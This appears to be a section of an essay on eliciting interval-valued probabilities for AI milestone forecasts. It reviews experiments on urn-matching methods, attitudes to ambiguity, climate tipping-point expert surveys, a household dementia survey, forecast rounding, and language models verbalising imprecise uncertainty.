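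In the experiments, the search lasted up to 12 rounds of two choices each. It ended sooner if it located the interval to within 15 percentage points, or to within 5 if the interval appeared to be a single probability. Participants then saw the resulting urn on a screen with two sliders, which set the minimum numbers of red and blue balls. They could move either slider, see which bet their answer implied for each urn, and change their answer before confirming it.

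Only the confirmed answer affected payment. The computer picked one choice from those on the screen and gave the participant the bet their answer implied they preferred. It might hold the minimum number of blue balls fixed, vary the minimum number of red, and offer a choice between a bet on red and a bet on the event. Or it might hold the red minimum fixed, vary the blue minimum, and offer a choice between a bet on blue and a bet on the opposite event. Someone who confirms their true interval gets the bet they prefer in every such choice.

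As the section on scoring rules explained, no continuous numerical score can make an honest interval strictly best. The urn method is consistent with that result because it rewards forecasters with bets whose odds are unknown, and because honesty is best only for people who consider each choice separately. The reported interval affects which choices the computer can pick. Suppose the computer is equally likely to pick any urn on the two lists. For the forecaster with an interval of 48–82%, honest reporting is worth about a 50% chance of the prize, but reporting 0–100% is worth a 60% chance because it leads to bets on more favorable urns.

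Abdellaoui and colleagues calculate that strategic participants would nearly always report 0%, 100% or 0–100%. Only one participant in the three experiments did so for more than half of the events. Professional forecasters competing for larger prizes might be quicker to notice that they could gain by reporting this way.

### Chips, temperatures and exam marks

The three experiments involved 233 students in France. Each winning bet paid €20, and the computer selected one of each student's choices to play for real. In the first experiment, 101 students bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, after seeing the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws with replacement. For each bag, about half of the students used the urn method, and the rest stated an interval directly.

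| Green chips in the sample | Median width, urn method | Median width, stated interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The intervals from the urn method narrowed sharply as the samples grew. Among students who saw half-green samples of both 4 and 100 draws, 49 out of 51 had a wider interval for the smaller sample. This is the best evidence that the method measures something like uncertainty about a probability. It also shows that people don't have complete belief inertia. In the formula for coin tosses given earlier, if a starting opinion is worth λ draws and can take any value, the interval has width λ / (n + λ) after n draws. The medians for half-green samples correspond to a λ of about 7, 18 and 11.

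Abdellaoui and colleagues also compared the intervals with the answer of a Bayesian who initially considers every mix equally likely. The interval contained that answer in 80% of cases, and when it didn't, the nearer end was on average less than 6 points away. The test is lenient because wide intervals pass it easily. For the half-green samples, the Bayesian answer is 50%, so any interval centred on 50% contains it.

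The other two experiments used natural events and produced interval-valued CDFs. In one, 80 students in Paris bet on whether the minimum temperature in Paris and in Sydney on a day in the previous winter had been below various levels. In the other, 52 business-school students bet on other candidates' marks in two entrance exams they had sat themselves. One exam was in mathematics, and the other required candidates to summarise a text. Students considered marks on the summary exam less predictable.

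The median student's average interval width was 0.23 for Paris and 0.28 for Sydney, though this difference could be due to chance. The average width was 0.09 for mathematics and 0.14 for the summary, a statistically clearer difference. Widths also varied significantly from one mark to another within each exam, so methods that assume a neo-additive credal set, with its equal widths, would have misdescribed the students' beliefs about exam marks. Equal widths were consistent with the temperature data.

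Almost every student's intervals had an average width above zero, including those of all 52 students in the exam experiment. This is weaker evidence against single probabilities than it looks, because a width can't be negative, so careless answers from someone with a precise belief can only increase it. Abdellaoui and colleagues checked that the search's limited accuracy didn't explain the result. Carelessness alone also probably wouldn't explain why widths followed the amount of evidence so closely.

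Some of the interval-valued CDFs fell where they should have risen. This was fairly common for temperatures, and about as common when the same students gave ordinary matching probabilities for Paris. For exam marks, students could see all their intervals together on a final screen and revise them, and the great majority gave curves that rose at every step. An organiser who asks about several dates for an AI milestone should probably let respondents review and revise their answers in the same way.

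### Pessimism and stated numbers

The organiser can calculate α from the recovered interval and the two matching probabilities. For the Paris temperatures, the students' median α was 0.80. In the funder's choice between a crash plan and the 2/7 split, the split was better for any α above about 0.75, so a student with the median α would have chosen it.

Students in the first experiment also stated a single probability for each bag. It fell inside the interval from the urn method 77% of the time and was on average 5 points below the midpoint. Pessimism about unknown odds would lower the stated probability if people partly report the weight they would act on. The slider started at zero, which may also have pulled answers down, even though the researchers set aside those that stayed close to zero.

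Asking people for their interval would be much quicker than taking them through dozens of choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are a fairly good approximation in aggregate but may be too wide when people have a lot of information. The medians in the table are less encouraging, because the median stated width was 0.50 for five of the six bags, whether the sample contained 4 draws or 100. That was close to the urn method's result for small samples, but the match could be a coincidence, since a width that hardly changes with the amount of evidence will be about right for some amount.

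Students with wider intervals under one method tended to have wider ones under the other, but the rank correlation was only 0.23. Stated intervals might therefore help estimate the average imprecision of a large group that knows little about a subject, but they are a poor guide to whether one forecaster's interval is wider than another's.

### One attitude for urns and events

The urn method works only if α is the same for the urn and the event. Hill defends this assumption by comparing it to a standard one in economics, that a person has the same utility for money whether or not they know the odds. If α measures a person's taste for imprecision, it seems natural that it should be the same for an urn as for interest rates or AI.

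If the attitudes differ, the recovered midpoint is still correct, but the recovered width is

true width × (2 × α for the event − 1) / (2 × α for the urn − 1).

Suppose a forecaster's true interval for arrival within four years is 18.5–59%, and their α is 0.8 for urns but 0.65 for AI. The recovered interval is about 29–49%, half as wide as the true one. The crash plan is better when the chance of arrival is above 28.6%. A funder who relied on the recovered interval would wrongly conclude that the plan is better under every probability the forecaster allows.

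Attitudes to ambiguity do seem to vary with the topic. In *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, Li, Müller and colleagues (2018) asked 66 students in Rotterdam to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with ten colours, on which of ten Indian districts a child came from, and, hypothetically, on which of ten viruses had caused a disease. The students had no reason to think any colour, district or virus more likely than another.

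| | Urn | District | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Insensitivity | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Implied α | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A student's insensitivity for the urn was almost unrelated to their insensitivity for the viruses, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Replacing the money prize with a shorter wait for money made little difference. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that a person has the same attitude to everything with unknown odds.

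The large differences in insensitivity don't by themselves count against the urn method, because insensitivity in a neo-additive credal set measures the width of the intervals, which may well differ between balls and viruses. In this model, 2α − 1 equals aversion divided by insensitivity, which gives the last row of the table. Because α is near one half, the difference between 0.59 and 0.54 is large enough that a method that used the urn to measure beliefs about the districts or viruses would recover less than half of the true width. These figures are rough, since aversion was not significantly different from zero for either the districts or the viruses.

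The estimate of 0.80 from Paris can't show whether students had the same attitude to urns and temperatures. The estimate is the shortfall in the matching probabilities divided by the recovered width. If the attitudes differ, the error in the recovered width makes the result equal the α for the urn, whatever the α for temperatures is.

Some violations would be detectable. Hill's main axiom rules out preferring a bet on a fully known urn to a bet on either side of an event while also preferring a bet on a completely unknown urn to a bet on either side. The first preference suggests a dislike of imprecision and the second a liking for it. Someone with both preferences has no matching urn, but smaller differences in attitude can't be detected this way.

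The assumption is especially doubtful for people who bet on their own field. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that basketball fans liked unknown odds when betting on basketball but disliked them for most other subjects. If AI forecasters similarly enjoy betting on their judgement about AI, their matching probabilities for a milestone and its opposite could add up to more than 1. No urn would match those probabilities. Because the search favours precise answers when it finds no clear pattern, it could then report a single probability for someone with a wide interval.

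Comparisons between one forecaster's intervals are safer. If a forecaster has the same α for every question about AI, the recovered widths are all wrong by the same factor. The organiser could still learn that the interval for 2035 is twice as wide as the one for 2028, without knowing how wide either is.

### An Automated Coder by January 2030

Every event in the three experiments was already settled or was settled on the spot. For a forecast about January 2030, the organiser would have to define the Automated Coder, appoint judges and hold the prize for about three years. The urn bets would also have to pay out then. If they paid at once, even a forecaster with a precise probability of 65%, who discounts future money at 5% a year and has an α of 0.8 for urns, would appear to have an interval of about 52–74%. The delay would make both bets on the milestone worth less than the urn bets, and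 under this method that difference would look like imprecision.

Waiting raises the usual problem that money may be worth more or less after advanced AI arrives. The forecaster's other interests can also hide the interval completely. Suppose the forecaster with an interval of 48–82% owns shares that would gain far more from an Automated Coder than the bet could pay, and considers the shares and the bet together. Arrival is then the good outcome whichever side they bet on, so they give it a weight of 55% in both bets. The two matching probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, so the method gives a precise 55%. If the same forecaster dreaded arrival, the method would give a precise 75%.

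Eliciting a whole timeline takes longer. Five dates could require 120 choices, not counting confirmation screens, and would still give only a lower and an upper curve. Hill's theory can identify the complete credal set, but that requires choices among plans with more than two possible payoffs. Hill illustrates the difference with an economist who thinks vaccine protection has a 20–80% chance of lasting. She puts the chance of a certain state of the economy at 70–90% if protection lasts and 30–60% if it doesn't. She would gladly bet at even odds on that state of the economy if the bet were cancelled when protection didn't last, but a capacity built from her simple bets wrongly predicts that she would refuse. An organiser who wants to know what chance a forecaster gives AI of arriving in the fifth year, if it hasn't arrived in the first four, should offer bets that are cancelled if AI arrives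 sooner.

The method would be least reliable for forecasters who are nearly neutral towards unknown odds. An error of 2 points in the sum of the two matching probabilities changes the recovered width by about 3 points when α is 0.8, but by 20 points when α is 0.55. Judging by the Dutch stock-market study, many AI forecasters may be nearly neutral. Some may have a single probability, while others may have a wide interval and an α close to one half. The organiser can learn the width of such an interval only by asking the forecaster.

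## What happens when people and language models are asked for intervals

An organiser who wants a range can ask for one, but nothing then rewards an honest answer. Researchers have asked climate scientists, older Americans and language models for ranges.

### Tipping points in the climate

Like AI forecasters, climate scientists have had to judge large, unprecedented events with few data and incomplete models. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked climate experts whether global warming would trigger any of five such events: a reorganisation of the Atlantic's currents, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift to a more persistent El Niño. Triggering an event meant starting it or making it inevitable. The experts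 considered three levels of warming up to the year 2200, measured from the temperature in 2000: less than 2°C, 2–4°C, and more than 4°C.

Each expert answering the questionnaire first said whether triggering the event was more likely than not, then ruled out verbal descriptions of its probability that clashed with their belief, and finally gave a lower and an upper bound. Of the 52 experts who took part in 2005 and 2006, nine declined to give any probabilities.

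A third of the intervals covered at least half the scale from 0 to 100%, as did 38% of those from experts answering about their strongest subject. Some of this width may come from how the question was framed rather than from doubt about a probability. Each level of warming covers many possible temperature paths, so an expert with a precise probability for every path could still have given a range for the level as a whole. A question about AI that assumes "no major slowdown" has the same problem, since many possible futures fit that description.

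Asking about a particular disaster may also make people take it more seriously. Kriegler and colleagues thought intervals reduced this bias, because an expert could express concern with a high upper end and doubt with a lower end of zero. Experts gave a lower end of zero in 71% of cases for the least warming, 33% for the middle level and 10% for the most. The analysis therefore focused on the lower ends.

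### A lower bound on at least one event

To combine the experts' intervals for one event, the researchers averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately. They doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also found the lowest average possible when each expert's weight could range from zero to twice the equal weight. If four experts gave lower ends of 0, 10, 30 and 60%, the average would be 25% with equal weights. The lowest possible average would be 5%, because the two lowest answers would each get half the weight.

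The next step was to find the chance that at least one of the five events is triggered, which depends on how the events are related. Suppose one event has a probability of 20% and another 30%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. If the first event doubles the probability of the second to 60%, the chance of both is 12%, so the chance of at least one is 20 + 30 − 12, or 38%. If the first never happens without the second, the chance of at least one is 30%. Experts were therefore also asked in the questionnaire how much triggering one event would raise or lower the probability of another.

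| Warming above the 2000 level | Lower bound for at least one event, equal weights | Lower bound, looser weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were almost all 100%, so they ruled out nothing. But the lower bounds were enough for Kriegler and colleagues to conclude that these were not the low-probability catastrophes that economists often assumed. One economic assessment had given a catastrophic loss of world output a probability of 1.2% at 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% at 6°C. (The comparison is rough, because nobody knew how much economic damage the five events would do.)

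This is a good example of wide intervals supporting a definite conclusion. The 16% and 56% rest on cautious assumptions about the experts' weights, but they are still averages, so a reader who trusts only the most sceptical experts could reject them. The researchers also repeated the calculation for many combinations, each using one expert's interval per event. The intervals based on looser weights contained at least 96% of the results. The experts were volunteers, and people who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part.

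A forecaster could use the same method for AI if several research programmes might each produce an Automated Coder. If the interval for each of five programmes starts at 5%, the lower bound for at least one success is about 23% if the programmes are independent, but only 5% if a common obstacle could stop them all. The forecaster would have to supply a judgement about how the programmes are related, because the separate intervals don't include it.

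### Likelihood and confidence

The verbal descriptions in the climate questionnaire came from an early version of the IPCC's likelihood scale. Each term on that scale stands for a fixed range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means 66–100%. The IPCC has a separate confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", which depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

An interval's position shows how likely the event is, and its width shows how much the evidence leaves open. A likelihood term alone can't show both, since someone with a precise probability of 70% and someone with an interval of 66–100% could both write "likely", and only the confidence level might reveal the difference. The terms can also mislead readers who don't know the scale. In its fourth assessment, in 2007, the IPCC did not consider abrupt climate changes likely in the 21st century. Because "likely"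 starts at 66%, that wording fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%.

People also sometimes report their confidence in a claim instead of its probability. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out that most people would be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. But a 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election gave confidence levels for its main judgements without using any of its official terms for probability. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker.

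An AI timeline forecast such as "20–40% by 2030, with medium confidence" would avoid this confusion and resemble the sets graded by confidence in the second section. However, nobody can check "medium confidence" against outcomes unless the forecaster also says how often such ranges should be right.

### Ranges in a household survey

In 2016, the US Health and Retirement Study, which regularly surveys older Americans, asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. It then asked anyone who gave a number whether it was exact or whether they had rounded or approximated. Those who had rounded or approximated could answer again with an unrounded number or a range.

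The follow-up separates two people who both say 30%. One may think the chance is 32% and prefer a simpler number, while the other may mean "somewhere between 20% and 40%". The survey had 1,255 usable responses:

| First answer | Exact number | Rounded from a precise number | Range | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 14% | 47% | 4% |
| 0% | 73% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 28% | 24% | 48% | 1% |
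| Anything else | 27% | 13% | 54% | 6% |

Nearly half of the respondents therefore had a range in mind, including a few who gave one without being prompted and some who first said they didn't know. More educated people were more likely to give a range, which makes it harder to dismiss ranges as a sign that people don't understand probabilities. The median width was 20 percentage points, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide.

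The answers also cast doubt on the idea that 50% usually means "don't know". People who had first said 50% were no more likely to give a range than people who had said something other than 0 or 50%, and their ranges had the same median width.

These figures depend on the survey's design. Respondents who called their number exact never heard that they could give a range, so the survey may have missed some imprecise beliefs. Those who did hear this also heard the examples "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent". These are 20, 10 and 20 points wide, and more than 60% of the people who gave ranges chose a width of 10 or 20 points, so some may have copied the examples. In the bag experiment of the previous section, stated widths also hardly changed with the amount of evidence.

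Analysts can't infer people's ranges from the single numbers they gave first. When people gave a number and then a range, the range excluded the number 31% of the time, and about half of those ranges missed it by more than 10 points. Perhaps the follow-up made them think harder. When people gave a range first and then had to choose a number, the number fell inside the range 91% of the time. AI surveys that collect both should probably ask for the range first.

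The best evidence that people give ranges because they lack information comes from another pair of questions. When asked about the chance of entering a nursing home, 46% of respondents had an imprecise answer. The share fell to 27% when they supposed they would never develop dementia, and to 25% when they supposed they would. Much of their uncertainty about nursing homes therefore came from uncertainty about dementia. A survey of AI researchers could use the same approach by asking for the chance of a milestone if governments slow development and the chance if they don't. If far fewer people gave ranges for these questions than for the unconditional one, much of the imprecision would come from uncertainty about policy rather than technology.

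### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded, which is related to whether forecasters lose information by giving ranges. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests. They divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

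| Average increase in the Brier score | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official US intelligence phrases | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal categories | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal categories | 31.4% | 562% |

The largest percentages partly reflect how low the superforecasters' scores were to begin with. If an event has a 2% chance, a forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. Rounding to seven equal categories changes the forecast to 7.1%, which raises the expected score by 0.0026, or 13%. If the chance is 40%, rounding a correct forecast to 35.7% raises the expected score by 0.0018, or less than 1%. Still, rounding to seven equal categories made the superforecasters' scores worse in every part of the scale, including the middle. The official phrases worsen scores less than seven equal categories do because they have narrow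 categories at each end.

The loss shows that differences within a category carried real information. If they had been noise, rounding would have helped. Rounding to seven equal categories worsens the average score by about 0.0017 if the forecasts are exactly right and spread evenly within each category, and improves it by the same amount if the forecasts within each category are unrelated to the true chances. The superforecasters were closer to the first case.

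These results count strongly against fixed categories but only weakly against intervals. Forecasters who report 10–30% for one event and 15–35% for another have distinguished between the two events. A scale with seven equal categories would put both midpoints, 20% and 25%, in the same category. A user who needs a single number can take the midpoints and keep the distinction. The results also cast doubt on a superforecaster's claim to have no reason to prefer any number in a wide interval for a short-run question. On average, superforecasters could make use of about eleven categories, each roughly nine points wide. This suggests that their intervals for such questions should usually be fairly narrow, and it supports Gregory Lewis's defence of precise geopolitical forecasts better than the fact that such forecasts beat chance.

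It is much less clear whether the result carries over to AI timelines. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts in the tournament, but they caution that their data don't show whether the result holds for forecasts several years ahead. If forecasters can't distinguish 20% from 25% for an AI milestone in 2045, the last digit is noise, and rounding might improve the forecast.

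### Advisers who agree on a range and advisers who don't

Vague forecasts can also mislead the people who receive them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the written report called this "a fair chance", which President Kennedy took to mean the odds were good. A range of 20–40% would also have been imprecise, but Kennedy could hardly have mistaken it for good odds.

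Even a numerical range can have different effects depending on who holds it. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested this with 61 engineering students in Paris, who considered a possible loss of €1,000. Two experts both gave the same precise probability of the loss, both gave the same range, or each gave a different precise probability. The students then chose between the risky loss and various certain losses. The certain loss they considered as bad as the risky one shows how seriously they took the risk.

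When the midpoint was 10%, the average results were:

| What the experts said | Certain loss that seemed equally bad |
|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said 0–20% | €221 |
| One said 0%, the other 20% | €102 |

The students treated the agreed range like a known probability of about 19%, and the disagreement like one of about 6%. If they were averaging the two experts' estimates, 6% would mean they gave 70% of the weight to the expert who was sure the loss wouldn't happen. They treated an agreed range of 80–100% like 86%. Agreed ranges thus pulled their responses towards the middle, as insensitivity would predict.

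Agreement and disagreement between experts produced different results only at midpoints of 10% and 90%, where one of the disagreeing experts said 0% or 100%. Baillon and colleagues think this happened because experts who express certainty get extra weight. In an experiment with students in Rotterdam, the agreed range of 0–20% again seemed worse than the disagreement, although here the disagreement was treated much like a plain 10%.

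The Rotterdam students also stated how likely they thought the loss was. When the experts agreed on a range, the students' answers matched its midpoint, so the extra weight they gave to a range of 0–20% seems to come from their attitude to ambiguity rather than their beliefs. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the students put the chance at 91% on average. This is one point above the midpoint, which fits the theory that certainty is persuasive but is weak support for it. All the losses were imaginary, and the students received the same fee whatever they chose.

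Readers of a timeline may therefore respond more strongly if everyone on a panel agrees on 0–20% for a dangerous milestone than if half the panel says 0% and the other half 20%. A forecaster who wants influence also has a reason to sound more certain than they are. The 35–65% in the AI Futures group's November forecast is less likely to have this effect, because neither end of the range expresses certainty. The experiments measured how people acted on the advice, not whether they trusted the advisers, so they don't show whether forecasters lose credibility by publishing a range.

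### Asking a language model

Language models can state probabilities in words when asked. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) wanted to tell whether a model is uncertain because a question has several good answers or because the model doesn't know the answer. For example, England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so a well-informed model asked for the host might split its confidence equally between "England" and "Wales". A model that knew nothing about cricket might do the same.

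The researchers used two main prompts. In the first, they asked the model how much it would pay for a bet on each possible answer, where a winning bet pays $1 and the prices must add up to $1. If the prices are spread evenly over several answers, the question is probably ambiguous. The bets are imaginary, so the model gains nothing by answering honestly. In the second, they asked for the lowest probability the model considers plausible for each answer and the highest it considers defensible. If the lower bounds add up to more than 100%, the program repeats the prompt.

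The researchers measure imprecision by subtracting the sum of the lower probabilities from 100%. With two possible answers and consistent intervals, the result is the width of either interval. In the earlier example of a yearly chance of 5–20%, the lower probabilities of arrival and no arrival within four years add up to 59.5%, so the imprecision is 40.5%. The calculation ignores the upper probabilities and the program doesn't check them, so a model could give nonsensical ones without affecting its score.

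In the first test, GPT-5 mini had to use examples to work out a hidden rule for scrambling words. The researchers made some puzzles ambiguous by randomly changing capital letters to lower case. As they changed more letters, the betting prices spread over more answers, but the imprecision of the intervals barely changed. When they gave the model more examples, its imprecision fell along with its error rate. The model's answers to an ordinary question about its confidence did not reflect this improvement. The two prompts separated ambiguity from ignorance fairly well, at least in a puzzle where the researchers controlled both.

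They then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed, on factual questions with one right answer. Each figure below is the chance that a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Question set | GPT-5, ordinary confidence | GPT-5, interval | Gemini, ordinary confidence | Gemini, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
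| MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Asking for intervals helped with Gemini but made almost no difference with GPT-5. Across both models and all the question sets, the interval prompt had the best average rank of the ten methods tested.

The models also tended to choose the answer they gave the highest lower probability. Yang and colleagues found that this maxmin-like rule predicted the models' answers better than the other rules they tried, including choosing the answer with the highest single probability. This does not show that the models are pessimistic about unknown odds, because they had no stake in the answers and the answer with the highest lower probability will often rank highest under other rules too.

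A model's stated interval can therefore be a useful warning that its answer may be wrong, but the tests don't show that the interval's endpoints are correct. A model that gave 45–55% whenever it was right and 40–60% whenever it was wrong would get a perfect result in the table, even though neither interval sensibly estimates its accuracy. The tests also don't show that the model has anything like a credal set before someone asks for one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model understands the prompt and that its stated uncertainty is roughly rational.

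They also tried building an interval from the highest and lowest probabilities that several models, or several runs of one model, gave for the same answer. Such an interval can help detect errors, but it measures disagreement, as a range across human forecasters does. Models that learned from similar text may agree and still be wrong.

Forecasts of AI milestones are harder to test than answers to factual questions because the outcomes aren't known yet. A model asked for the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 might only repeat the range of opinions in its training data. But the organiser can check whether its intervals are consistent without knowing the outcome. If the model gives 30–60% for arrival, it should give 40–70% for no arrival, and neither end of the interval for arrival should fall when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2035. The organiser can also ask the same model differently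 worded versions of the question in separate conversations, which the surveys of AI researchers did not do with their respondents. If a model's interval is 30–40% under one wording and 60–70% under another, neither width is a good measure of how uncertain its forecast is.
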